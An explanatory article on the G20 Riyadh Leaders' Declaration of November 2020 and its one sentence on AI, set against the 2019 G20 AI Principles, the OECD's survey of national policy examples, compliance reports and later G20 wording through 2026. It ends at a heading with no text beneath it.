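# The G20 Riyadh Leaders' Declaration of November 2020 and Artificial Intelligence

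## The G20, its 2019 AI principles and the 2020 summit

The G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020) has 38 numbered paragraphs, mostly about the COVID-19 pandemic and its economic damage. The leaders of nineteen countries and the European Union agreed it by video at the Riyadh Summit on 21 and 22 November 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency of the group. Artificial intelligence (AI) comes up in one sentence of paragraph 19, where the leaders promised further discussion and took note of a collection of national policy examples. Those examples relate to the G20 AI Principles, ten non-binding items that the group had adopted in 2019. The importance of the sentence depends on what kind of body the G20 is and on what its members had already accepted about AI.

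### How the G20 makes a declaration

The G20, or Group of Twenty, began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of state and government began meeting as the G20 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. In 2020 the members were the European Union and nineteen countries: five in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina), four in western Europe (Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy), six in Asia (China, Japan, India, South Korea, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia), and Russia, Turkey, Australia and South Africa. The International Institute for Sustainable Development put their share of world economic output at around 85%. Spain, Jordan, Singapore and Switzerland attended that year as guests. The African Union became a member in 2023.

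The G20 has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. Members defended this as a strength in the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), an official assessment of the group's first twenty summits. Each year one member holds the presidency, sets the agenda and hosts the summit, with help from the previous and next holders. Finance ministries and central banks run one track of the work. Sherpas, the leaders' personal envoys, run the other, which covers health, trade, employment and digital policy. *The G20*, an explainer from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), says the two tracks hold over 100 meetings a year in total. *G20 Riyadh Summit*, a press release on PR Newswire, put the number for 2020 at more than 170.

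AI policy belongs to the sherpa track. In 2020 the Digital Economy Task Force, a group of officials, prepared the papers, and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body) supplied background research. The digital economy ministers issued a declaration with four annexes on 22 July. Their work was one of many inputs to the leaders' text. The annex to the Leaders' Declaration lists 25 ministerial declarations, communiqués and statements from that year, so a subject with a whole annex at ministerial level can easily get only a clause at the summit.

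Leaders adopt the final text by consensus, so a single objection can hold up a phrase. Where members disagree, the drafters look for wording that every member can accept. In the climate paragraphs of the Riyadh text, for example, only those signatories to the Paris Agreement "who confirmed at Osaka their determination to implement it" reaffirmed their commitment, which let any other member accept the paragraph without making the pledge. The choice of verb serves a similar purpose throughout. In diplomatic usage, leaders who "endorse" a document put their authority behind it, those who "welcome" it show looser approval, and those who "take note" of it acknowledge it without approving it.

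G20 agreements lack the force of international law and depend on each government's political will, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?*, though they can still shape global rules and norms. SAIIA expects a participating state to carry out most of the agreed points but usually not all of them. Follow-up is weak because each new presidency brings its own priorities. In the 2025 review, a majority of members said insufficient continuity from year to year had helped make the group less effective.

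### The ten AI principles of June 2019

The text of the G20 AI Principles comes from the OECD. In May 2018 an OECD committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 people from government, industry, civil society, trade unions and universities. The experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The committee drew on their final paper to draft the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019.

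The OECD (2019) announced that day that all 36 of its members at the time had signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Six G20 countries had not: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. A G20 version could mainly add their support.

Less than three weeks later, G20 trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached the AI principles to their *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described this as the first agreement on AI principles in the G20. The annex has two sections of five items each.

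| Item | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Everyone with a stake in AI should steer it toward benefits for people and the planet, such as less inequality and a protected environment. |
| 1.2 Human-centered values and fairness | Organizations and people who run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as room for human decision. |
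| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | They should let people know when they are dealing with AI, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge the outcome. |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions. Operators should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risk continuously. |
| 1.5 Accountability | Those who run AI should answer for its proper functioning and for respecting the items above. |
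| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Governments should consider long-term public funding, including for open and representative datasets. |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Governments should support infrastructure and safe ways of sharing data and knowledge. |
| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Governments should consider controlled trials of AI systems, and adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition. |
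| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labor market transformation | Governments should help people gain skills and support workers whom AI displaces. |
| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Governments should share knowledge, promote common technical standards and develop comparable measures of AI. |

"Trustworthy AI", a phrase that recurs through the annex, is the OECD and G20 term for AI that meets the five items in the first section. Four of the five make the duty depend on the context and the state of the art, which leaves a company or ministry a good deal of room to decide what compliance means in its own case.

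The ten items match the OECD's wording apart from spelling and punctuation. The ministers left out the OECD's opening definitions of an AI system, its lifecycle, "AI actors" and stakeholders, although the G20 annex uses several of these terms. The OECD also recommended that adhering governments "promote and implement" the principles, and told its committee to monitor the results and report back within five years. The G20 annex has no equivalent of either provision.

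One line at the head of the annex replaces them, stating that the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1 and "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2. Members therefore backed the five principles, which set out values for AI in general, but only acknowledged the five recommendations, which advise governments on what to do. The ministers gave no reason for this in the statement. One plausible reason is that governments found it easier to support broad values than a list of policies for themselves, particularly the six that had not signed the OECD text. The body of the statement fits this explanation, since it calls the annex non-binding and describes the policy part as guidance "for consideration by policy makers".

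The distinction between the principles and the recommendations is easy to miss because the whole annex is titled "G20 AI Principles". Officials still observed it in 2020, when the Digital Economy Task Force sent governments a questionnaire requesting policy examples. The OECD's *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020) reproduces the questionnaire, which had separate questions about the principles that the G20 had "supported" and the recommendations of which it "took note".

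At their Osaka summit later in June 2019, the G20 leaders committed themselves to "a human-centered approach to AI" and said they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles". "Welcome" is more favorable than "take note of" but falls short of "endorse". The OECD (2024) nonetheless wrote, in a report on its own recommendation, that leaders had "endorsed" the G20 principles.

Neither the G20 annex nor the OECD recommendation is legally binding, but the OECD treats its recommendation as a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to implement it. The annex carries no such expectation, so the six G20 countries that had not adhered to the OECD text made a weaker commitment than the rest. The case for taking non-binding principles seriously rests on precedents such as the OECD's privacy guidelines, which the OECD cited in its 2019 announcement and which underlie many privacy laws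 in the United States, Europe and Asia. The example is fair, but it shows what can happen over decades and is little guide to what a G20 government had to do by 2020.

The OECD revised its recommendation in 2023 and again in 2024, so the two texts now differ. Among other changes, the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm. The 2019 annex, the version the leaders had before them at the Riyadh summit, has no such provision.

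### The Saudi presidency and the pandemic

Saudi Arabia had planned its G20 presidency around the theme "Realizing Opportunities of the 21st Century for All", which aimed to empower people, safeguard the planet and shape new frontiers. The pandemic disrupted that plan within weeks. Finance ministers issued their first regular communiqué on 23 February and an extraordinary statement on the virus on 6 March. King Salman chaired an emergency leaders' summit by video on 26 March (IISD, *G20 Leaders Pledge Cooperation to Address Pandemic's Health, Economic and Trade Implications*).

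The leaders promised to "do whatever it takes to overcome the pandemic" and to put over $5 trillion into the world economy, according to Dawn's *G20 leaders to inject $5 trillion into global economy* (2020). The money was to come through members' own fiscal measures and guarantees rather than a common fund. The leaders were also answering complaints, reported by the Pakistani newspaper The News, that the G20 had been slow to respond. By then the virus had killed more than 21,000 people.

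Ministers then issued emergency statements on trade, energy, agriculture, jobs, tourism and, on 30 April, the digital economy. Ten of the year's 25 ministerial texts have "extraordinary" in their titles. Regular work continued too, and the digital ministers issued their planned declaration in July with AI still on the agenda. The leaders' summit in November also took place by video.

Human rights groups objected to Saudi Arabia as host from the start. In January 2020 Amnesty International, Transparency International and CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society organizations, announced that they would stay out of the Civil 20, the G20's official channel for such groups. They cited the jailing of Saudi activists and the 2018 murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The November press release on PR Newswire still described the Civil 20 as one of eight "engagement groups" that had brought outside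 views into policy-making.

### What filled the declaration

After an opening paragraph, the Leaders' Declaration has four parts. Part A (paragraphs 2 to 9) is entirely about the pandemic and its economic consequences. The leaders promised to "spare no effort" to secure affordable and equitable access to vaccines, tests and treatments, and supported COVAX, the international scheme for distributing vaccines.

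Debt takes up two long paragraphs of the same part. The Debt Service Suspension Initiative let poor countries postpone payments owed to other governments, and the leaders confirmed its extension to June 2021. By 13 November, 46 countries had asked to take part, with an estimated $5.7 billion of payments deferred for 2020. This was well below the $14 billion that the G20 advertised in a press release quoted by IISD. The leaders also complained that private creditors were not taking part. For countries in deeper trouble, they endorsed a Common Framework for restructuring debt, using a firmer verb than they did for AI. Five years later, the Council on Foreign Relations reported that only four countries had requested relief under it: Chad, Ethiopia, Ghana and Zambia.

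Part B (paragraphs 10 to 21) is about recovery and has the most paragraphs. The first two are on health, and later ones cover trade, travel, the International Monetary Fund, infrastructure and financial regulation. The digital economy comes in paragraph 19, between money laundering and international tax. Part C (22 to 28) deals with inequality, including jobs, women's empowerment, education and migration. The leaders discussed most of these subjects in terms of the harm the pandemic had done. Part D (29 to 38) covers the environment, energy, climate, farming and water, then closes with thanks and future hosts.

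In its *Evaluation of the 2020 G20 Leaders Declaration*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) found few new policies or commitments in the declaration and too much repetition of other G20 initiatives and statements. Some repetition is expected because a leaders' declaration collects what ministers have already agreed. Readers therefore need the earlier documents to tell whether a given line is a new decision.

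*The 2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Commitments* (Warren, 2020), compiled for the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, lists 107 separate commitments in the declaration. Health and the fight against crime and corruption have 14 each, trade has 10 and macroeconomic policy has 9. The digital economy has three, including the sentence on AI, which is number 50 on the list.

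## What the declaration says about AI, and what followed

The sentence on AI in the G20 Leaders' Declaration is the tenth of eleven in paragraph 19, which is headed "Digital Economy". The leaders started with connectivity, which they credited with helping the pandemic response and keeping economic activity going, and took note of a paper of policy options for digitalizing businesses. They then acknowledged the importance of "data free flow with trust". This phrase, which G20 leaders had used at Osaka in 2019, means letting data cross borders freely while protecting privacy and security.

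The leaders then supported an "open, fair, and non-discriminatory environment" that protects and empowers consumers, and listed privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security as challenges to address. After a sentence on bringing more people online, they welcomed a collection of security practices. The sentence on AI comes next, and the paragraph ends with the leaders welcoming two more papers, one on smart mobility (digital technology in transport) and one on measuring the digital economy.

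The safeguards in paragraph 19 concern data and consumers. They could apply to an AI system that uses personal data, but the leaders did not make that connection.

### The promise in the AI sentence

The leaders wrote that they "will continue to promote multi-stakeholder discussions", meaning discussions that include companies, researchers, civil society groups and others alongside governments. This commits them to carry on with something they were already doing. They made the promise as a group and gave no ministry, member or international organization a task.

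The purpose of the discussions is "to advance innovation and a human-centered approach to Artificial Intelligence". "Innovation" here could mean innovation in AI or innovation in general. "Human-centered" repeats the Osaka wording of 2019, and the leaders again did not define it. The two aims can conflict. For instance, requiring a person to review automated decisions before they take effect may protect people but slow down a new product. The leaders did not indicate which aim should come first.

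The sentence ends with the leaders "taking note of" the Examples, the collection of national policies that ministers had attached to their July declaration. The leaders' declaration mentions the G20 AI Principles only in the title of that collection. The leaders did not welcome, support or reaffirm the principles in their own words.

The declaration sets no deadline, budget, measure of progress or reporting requirement for this promise. Governments could keep it by holding a conference, and could probably break it only by dropping the subject.

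### Noting, welcoming and endorsing

The leaders welcomed three of the five papers named in paragraph 19 and took note of the other two, but endorsed nothing in the paragraph. These verbs came from the G20's July ministerial declaration (2020).

| Paper | Digital ministers, July 2020 | Leaders, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy options for digitalizing businesses | "note" | "take note of" |
| Examples of national AI policies | "note" | "taking note of" |
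| Security practices | "welcome" | "welcome" |
| Smart mobility practices | "welcome" | "welcome" |
| Roadmap for measuring the digital economy | "welcome" | "welcome" |

In November the leaders kept the ministers' ranking in every case, including the weaker verb that ministers had chosen for the AI paper four months earlier. The ministers also stated in the Examples that including a policy "does not imply endorsement by G20 countries". Describing the Examples as endorsed at Riyadh contradicts both texts.

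The leaders used "endorse" elsewhere in the declaration, in 13 of its 38 paragraphs. They endorsed guidelines on digital financial services for young people, women and small firms, and an agenda on technology in infrastructure. They also endorsed a "Menu of Policy Options" on access to opportunities, which governments could use or ignore much as they could the AI examples, so neither a digital subject nor a voluntary format ruled out endorsement.

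The ranking of these verbs is a drafting convention, and the declaration does not define them, but the G20 Research Group's count of commitments gives the ranking some independent support. Warren counted as commitments nearly all the sentences in which the leaders endorsed a document, and none in which they only welcomed one. The list includes the AI sentence but not the other paper of which paragraph 19 "takes note", probably because "will continue to promote" announces future action and noting a document does not.

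### What the leaders kept from July

The digital ministers had given AI four paragraphs under the heading "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". They first listed the benefits they hoped for, including economic growth, better health and less inequality, and then the areas AI might affect, including the future of work, critical systems, security and human rights.

The ministers' next paragraph went further than the Tsukuba annex of 2019, in which they had only taken note of the recommendations to governments. They now supported both sections of the G20 AI Principles and added, "We each commit to advance the G20 AI Principles, in accordance with national priorities." The last five words let each government decide which principles to advance and how fast, but the sentence still commits each country to act, which the leaders' sentence does not.

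The ministers noted the Examples "as a first step", which implies that more steps should follow. They also welcomed the Saudi presidency's AI Dialogue and promoted further discussions "consistent with the G20 AI Principles".

From all this the leaders kept the human-centered approach, the discussions and the note of the Examples. They left out:

- the word "trustworthy", which appears nowhere in their declaration;
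- the possible effects on work, critical systems and human rights;
- support for the AI Principles, in either section;
- each member's own commitment to advance them;
- the description of the Examples as a first step.

The leaders also made innovation an explicit aim of the discussions. The ministers had mentioned innovation among the benefits of AI and the subjects of the Examples, but had tied the discussions to the principles rather than to innovation.

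The leaders did not explain these choices. They also shortened the coverage of other digital subjects. In July, ministers had given five paragraphs to smart cities and six to measurement, but in November each got only part of a sentence. The omissions are therefore weak evidence of a change of mind about AI. The July declaration also remained in place, and it is a fuller and firmer record of what G20 governments had accepted on AI by the end of 2020, though heads of state and government did not sign it.

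### Principles without common policies

The Federation of German Industries complained in 2020 that the leaders had agreed few new policies, and the declaration's sentence on AI fits that description. The G20's AI principles describe what good AI should be like. One is that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. A policy would specify which companies must tell them, in what form, who checks, and what happens to a company that does not. Neither the ministers nor the leaders decided these details for the group as a whole.

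Researchers writing for the next presidency asked for more. *Human-centric AI: From principles to actionable and shared policies*, a 2021 brief by Casalone, Floridi and colleagues, appears in a collection from the Global Solutions Initiative, a research network that follows the G20. The collection also includes a brief by Fay and Medhora on a global governance framework for digital technologies. The word "shared" in the first title is important because, although many G20 governments had their own AI policies by 2020, a company selling one system in several countries could still face a different test in each, and people in a country with weak rules gained little from strict rules elsewhere.

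The ministers justified exchanging examples by arguing that it was too early to do more. They wrote in the Examples that most national strategies were recent or unfinished and that "few policies have existed for long enough to conduct evaluations". They described much experimentation and concluded that governments could learn by sharing their experience. This argument was reasonable in 2020. There was almost no evidence about which models worked, so if the G20 had picked one for everybody, members could have locked in a bad one.

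But the case for exchange depends on someone evaluating the policies later. If governments only collect descriptions of policies, readers learn what each country has tried but very little about the results. Neither the ministers nor the leaders set a date for evaluations. The case is also weaker where experimentation is less useful, as with common technical standards, whose value lies in countries using the same ones. The G20 AI Principles already recommended work on such standards, and in July the ministers had strengthened their support for that recommendation.

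Another practical objection to the critics is that the need for consensus might have made detailed common rules impossible, whatever the leaders thought of them. A modest alternative would have been a timetable for reporting on the ten existing items, which would have needed no agreement on new rules.

### Did governments do what they promised?

The G20 Research Group and a partner team at RANEPA, a Russian state academy, check each year whether members have kept a sample of their summit commitments. The *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Noh and Ignatov, 2021) assessed 20 of the 107 commitments, and the AI sentence was not among those assessed.

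The teams aimed to keep each policy area's share of the total, and the digital economy got one of the 20 places. It went to another sentence from paragraph 19, about an open environment and protecting consumers. Members averaged +0.80 on it, on a scale where +1 is full compliance, 0 is partial and −1 is none. The teams convert that score to 90%. The average for all 20 commitments was +0.72, or 86%.

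One selection criterion was whether researchers could measure performance. The AI sentence would have been a poor candidate because a promise to keep promoting discussions gives them little to measure. The Riyadh leaders' AI promise therefore has no compliance score, and the 90% score for consumers should not be used as one.

The discussions continued in August 2021, when digital ministers met in Trieste under Italy's presidency. The G20 digital ministers' declaration (2021) followed the "first step" of 2020 with another collection of policy examples, this time on helping small firms and start-ups adopt AI. Its annexes also included terms of reference for a Digital Economy Working Group, which succeeded the task force that had prepared the 2020 papers.

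The G20 leaders made a stronger promise at Rome that autumn, to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups. They also referred to "trustworthy human-centered" AI, adding the word "trustworthy", which the Riyadh leaders had left out. This time the researchers did assess the AI commitment. In *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report*, Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov (2022) looked at what each member did between 1 November 2021 and 14 October 2022 in the five areas covered by the Principles' recommendations to governments.

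Only "strong" action counted, meaning concrete steps backed by things such as money, changes in law or new institutions. A member scored +1 if it took strong action in all five areas and some of that action was for small firms or start-ups. Members that fell short of this scored 0 if they took strong action in at least one area and −1 if they took none.

Ten members complied fully: Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Nine, including Canada, Germany and Saudi Arabia, complied in part. South Africa was the only member that did not comply, scoring −1. The average score was +0.45, or 73%.

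This is a useful record of government activity but a doubtful guide to whether AI in these countries became more trustworthy. The test covered the recommendations to governments and left out the five values-based principles, so a member could get the top score without adding any human rights protections or requirements to explain automated decisions. Some of the evidence was only loosely about AI. For example, Argentina's entry includes grants for digital transformation and 950 million pesos for 68 "knowledge economy" projects. The method also does not separate what governments did because of the G20 from what they would have done anyway.

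Under the Rome standard, Dawe and colleagues did not count taking part in bilateral or multilateral discussions as strong action. By that test, governments could have done everything in the Riyadh sentence and earned no credit. Their background section, however, described the 2020 leaders as "taking into account" the Examples, which is a stronger claim than taking note of them.

### The wording after Rome

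The verb that G20 members attach to the AI Principles has changed several times since 2019.

| Date | Who | Treatment of the G20 AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Leaders, Osaka | "welcome" |
| July 2020 | Digital ministers, by video | "support", for both sections |
| November 2020 | Leaders, Riyadh | Only in the title of the Examples |
| October 2021 | Leaders, Rome | "will advance the implementation" |
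| November 2025 | Leaders, Johannesburg | "reaffirm" |
| September 2026 | Innovation ministers, Chapel Hill | "acknowledge" |

In between, the presidencies of Indonesia, India and Brazil moved the discussion toward development. The G20 digital ministers' declaration (2024) from Maceió, Brazil, put AI under the heading of inclusive sustainable development and reducing inequality. At Johannesburg the following year, the G20 leaders recalled the New Delhi declaration of 2023 and the Rio de Janeiro declaration of 2024 as earlier commitments on AI, but did not mention Riyadh, Rome or the Bali summit of 2022 in that passage.

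The Johannesburg declaration covers AI at far greater length than the Riyadh one. The leaders gave AI its own section and listed matters that governments "must" address, including human rights, explainability, human oversight, bias and regulation. They welcomed a voluntary AI for Africa Initiative meant to widen access to computing power, training and data. They also recognized a role for the United Nations in international cooperation on AI. The declaration includes most of the risks that the ministers had named in 2020 and the Riyadh leaders had omitted.

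The United States, however, did not attend the Johannesburg summit. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency* attributes its absence to its opposition to South Africa's theme of "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability" and its open hostility toward the host. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* described major economies as increasingly aligned on AI for development and warned that the United States risked being left out. But the United States held the next presidency, excluded South Africa from its meetings, and set a different agenda.

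On 1 September 2026, as ministers gathered in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the United States wanted members not to set up new institutions to govern AI. Canada had signaled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Stan noted that governments cite the G20's language when they act at home.

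The next day, ministers agreed a text close to the American position. In the G20's innovation ministerial statement (2026), they called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies, while leaving room for international discussions. They proposed no new body. They acknowledged the G20 AI Principles as part of the group's previous work, which is weaker wording than "reaffirm". The *G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026), a list of nine aims on AI skills and training, also mentions the principles. The aims include voluntary sharing of information about what works.

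Ministers also adopted the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which advise governments to apply existing rules for each sector where they can, and to write new ones only for problems that current law cannot adequately handle. The principles also advise governments to consider, when weighing a regulation, what people lose if a technology arrives late or never. This guidance is more specific than the Riyadh sentence and favors lighter regulation, but it is no more binding. Fingerlakes1.com, a local news site in New York State, noted in *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) that the White House had announced no funding, enforcement or deadlines for the work on AI skills.

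Ministers still expressed concern for safety. They wrote of "secure and trustworthy" AI throughout the text, accepted "risk-based approaches" to deployment, and kept the term "human-centric". But they dropped the Johannesburg leaders' statement that a list of specific risks must be addressed.

It is still uncertain whether the leaders will adopt this wording. They meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a volume of leaders' essays. In his essay, Xi Jinping calls for "just, equitable" governance of AI. RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) reports that a Russian ambassador said on 4 December that negotiators still disagreed over several sections of the draft declaration.

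## The national policy examples and the other task force papers

The Examples that the Riyadh leaders noted began with a short questionnaire. In 2020 the Saudi presidency asked governments in the Digital Economy Task Force which of their policies supported the G20 AI Principles. Each government could name up to two policies for the five values-based principles and up to two more for the five recommendations on national policy. Strategies, guidance, regulations and laws all qualified. A policy counted if it aimed to support the principles or had that effect.

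The OECD compiled the answers into a background report of more than 70 pages, which describes individual policies country by country. Ministers attached a three-page summary of this material to their July declaration as Annex 1, and the leaders took note only of that summary.

Seventeen of the nineteen member countries and the European Commission answered the questions, according to the box in which the OECD reproduced them. Singapore, Spain, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates also responded. India is not listed, and the OECD took information on India's policies from the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, an online database launched in February 2020. The OECD had no information on South Africa or on Jordan, one of the year's guests.

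The OECD report is unclear about the source of its entries for Russia and the European Union. The box lists Russia as a respondent, but a note under Table A, the report's summary of policies by country, attributes Russia's entries to the database. The box also lists the European Commission as a respondent, but then credits the database for the EU's entries. Perhaps both sent partial answers and OECD staff filled in the rest.

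### Annex 1: actions without countries

Ministers grouped general descriptions of policies under the ten principles without naming any country. They described the list as "non-exhaustive" and "not meant to be prescriptive", and also included a disclaimer about endorsement.

| Principle or recommendation | Types of action | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | 3 | National strategies; medium-term plans; guidance and frameworks |
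| Human-centered values and fairness | 3 | Ethics principles; directives for government use of AI; self-assessment guides |
| Transparency and explainability | 2 | Directives, including on automated decisions; self-assessment guides |
| Robustness, security and safety | 2 | Coverage in directives and guides; research into practical tools |
| Accountability | 2 | Coverage in directives; research into practical tools |
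| AI research and development | 6 | Research strategies; technology roadmaps; research centers; project grants; standards roadmaps; plans for agencies' use of standards |
| Digital ecosystem | 2 | Data authorities and ecosystems; open and synthetic data |
| Enabling policy environment | 3 | Advisory councils; national AI centers; guidance on regulation |
| Human capacity and the labor market | 3 | Education for children; training for all ages; research on AI and work |
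| International cooperation | 3 | Work in international organizations; talks on standards; joint projects with outside groups |

There are 12 types of action for the values and 17 for the policy recommendations. Only about seven of the 12 are distinct, because directives or guidelines on using AI appear under four of the five values, and self-assessment guides and research into tools also recur. None of the 29 is a law that binds companies, although governments had been invited to name legislation in the questionnaire.

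Readers can often use the background report to identify the policy being described. For instance, the line on automated decisions contains the same four legal principles (transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness) that the OECD listed for Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive applies to systems that federal institutions developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Departments must assess a system's risks, publish the results and explain decisions to the people affected, and they face consequences for not complying.

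In Annex 1 these duties look much like a voluntary guide. An official in another government who liked the idea could not tell from the annex that it came from Canada or was compulsory there.

### What the OECD found

The entries support the ministers' remark that most policies were recent or unfinished. The OECD described 26 policies under the first three principles, and 11 of them were drafts, consultations or plans awaiting a decision or implementation. Brazil's strategy was out for public consultation, Spain's still needed approval and a budget, and Turkey was still preparing two documents.

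Few of the national policies could be evaluated yet, so the OECD advised governments to build reviews into their policies from the start. Ministers left this advice out of Annex 1.

They also left out the OECD's most critical finding, that few policies gave priority to robustness, security and safety, or to accountability. Of the 26 entries, 20 came under inclusive growth, five under human-centered values and one, the Canadian directive, under transparency. The OECD wrote "No specific initiatives were listed" for the two remaining principles, but added that broad strategies and research programs covered both to some extent.

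The OECD used "accountability" to mean that organizations should make sure their AI systems work properly and be able to demonstrate it, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing audits where justified. It used "robustness" to mean withstanding adverse conditions, including attacks on a system's security. The survey therefore gave the least coverage to whether AI systems worked reliably and who had to answer for them when they did not.

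Still, this is weak evidence that governments had no rules on these matters. The OECD pointed out that existing consumer protection law defines unreasonable safety risks. A ministry that received a questionnaire about AI might not have thought to mention its general product safety rules.

Many governments preferred to fund research. Germany, for example, was paying €11 million for ten projects to make machine learning more transparent and explainable. The OECD suggested steering public research toward accountability and fairness as well. Such projects may produce useful tools, but a research grant does not oblige a company or ministry to use them.

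Table A gives a more favorable impression than its entries support. It has a box for each country under each of the ten principles, and most are filled. Many contain only a note that a national strategy "addressed" the subject or, in several boxes for Indonesia and Italy, that a future strategy will address it.

### Why the answers cannot show compliance

Governments picked their own examples, so the survey had no way to detect failures. A government that published ethics guidelines while running a biased system for welfare payments could have reported only the guidelines.

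The answers also show little about the G20's influence. Germany adopted its AI strategy in November 2018 and Korea introduced its ethics guidelines the same year, before the G20 had any AI principles. The principles therefore cannot have led to either policy, though both policies may fit them well.

Testing compliance would require evidence from outside the survey. In Canada's case, a researcher could list the automated systems in federal use, count how many had a published risk assessment, and ask people whether the explanations they received were useful. Measuring the directive's effect would be harder still, because it would require a comparison with the period before the directive or with departments it did not cover.

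Marc Rotenberg, who directed an advisory group on technology policy, raised some of these problems at the time. He wrote in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *OECD Report Examines Implementation of AI Principles* that reporting on policy goals is often uneven and relies heavily on trusting what countries report about themselves. He still credited the task force with a substantial survey, and he hoped the 2021 meeting would show whether governments had started work on robustness and accountability. His judgment seems fair. The survey was a useful first overview of what governments were trying, which is roughly how ministers had presented it.

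### Three of the policies since 2020

Entries that looked alike in the background report went on to have very different fates.

The European Commission published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020 and took comments until 14 June. The paper proposed a common European approach, partly because separate national rules could fragment the EU's single market. One part dealt with research and investment, and another set out elements of a future law, with particular attention to high-risk systems.

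That law is now the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with some duties still to come at the end of 2026. According to the law firm White & Case, most of it applies in every member state without national legislation. Certain systems used in recruitment, for example, count as high-risk and, according to the OECD (2024), must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, robustness and accuracy.

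The White Paper led to binding rules on robustness and documentation, but in 2020 the OECD had listed it under inclusive growth. It therefore did not appear under either of the two principles for which the survey seemed to have the least material. The Examples also had little influence on the Act, since the Commission had published its proposals before ministers adopted the Examples. The OECD's own influence is easier to trace, because EU lawmakers used its updated definition of an AI system.

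The United States had submitted a draft memorandum, dated January 2020, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It advised federal agencies on how to approach AI in the private sector, and aimed to involve the public, limit "regulatory overreach" and promote trustworthy technology. The office issued the final version on 17 November 2020, four days before the Riyadh summit.

The memorandum guided agencies and did not create a general law for AI companies. The United States still has no comprehensive federal framework, and White & Case describes regulation as developing mainly in the states. The memorandum's caution about new rules has outlasted the administration that wrote it and is recognizable in the G20 ministers' Carolina Principles of 2026.

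Argentina's National Plan for AI was the most ambitious of the three on paper. It was meant to guide policy until 2030 and covered skills, data, computing power, research, public services, jobs and ethics. It provided for an ethics committee and agreements with cloud companies to support AI in ten institutions. The OECD described it in 2020 as "pending implementation", with a request for money in that year's budget.

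The government that drew up the plan left office in December 2019, and the plan seems to have lapsed. By 2024 the OECD was citing Argentina for a set of ethics principles on developing AI. Nine of Argentina's ten boxes in Table A are based on the national plan, and the tenth refers to an education program, so a single change of government could undo almost everything listed for the country.

Japan, South Korea and Italy, which were also in the survey, have since passed national AI laws, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In 2020, Italy was finalizing its first strategy, and Japan and South Korea had listed strategies and ethical principles.

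### The other task force papers

The paper on security practices, Annex 4 of the G20 ministers' declaration, is also a list of examples that governments sent in, but it names the country behind each one and often links to the original document. The examples fall under eight headings and range from the EU's data protection law to an Australian guide on turning on automatic updates. The paper was meant to help organizations, including small firms, protect themselves.

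Ministers attached a similar disclaimer about endorsement to this list, so they could name countries and stay neutral about their policies. They did not explain why they left the names out of the AI list. South Africa, which is missing from the AI survey, has several entries on security, including its cybersecurity policy framework and data protection act.

Annex 2, on smart mobility, offers advice under seven headings, including protecting travelers' data, making different transport services work together and training public officials. On AI, ministers suggested that governments promote impact assessments of algorithms that make decisions in transport, in line with the G20 AI Principles, and audit those assessments against the observed effects. They also encouraged public agencies or trusted third parties to develop the ability to audit data.

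This is more specific than most of Annex 1, which mentions risk management and testing but not an assessment followed by an audit. A city that used an algorithm to plan bus routes, for instance, could estimate in advance which neighborhoods would lose service, and auditors could later compare the estimate with real travel times. But the mobility advice is optional (governments "could consider" it), and it concerns areas "where clearly demonstrated harms may exist". That condition might delay an assessment until a system has already done damage.

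The measurement roadmap in Annex 3 addresses statisticians' lack of a shared definition of the digital economy. The Saudi presidency proposed one that covers all economic activity that relies on, or gains significantly from, digital technology, services or data. Ministers then encouraged governments to improve their indicators, collect comparable data, publish the results and train statistical staff. The roadmap does not mention AI, even though the G20 AI Principles recommend developing internationally comparable measures of it.

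The fifth paper, on digitalizing businesses during COVID-19, came from the Saudi presidency and is not among the four annexes. It describes policies and practices for keeping firms running through the pandemic. Ministers added that these policies and practices should be "consistent with national circumstances".

### How the OECD carried on the stocktaking

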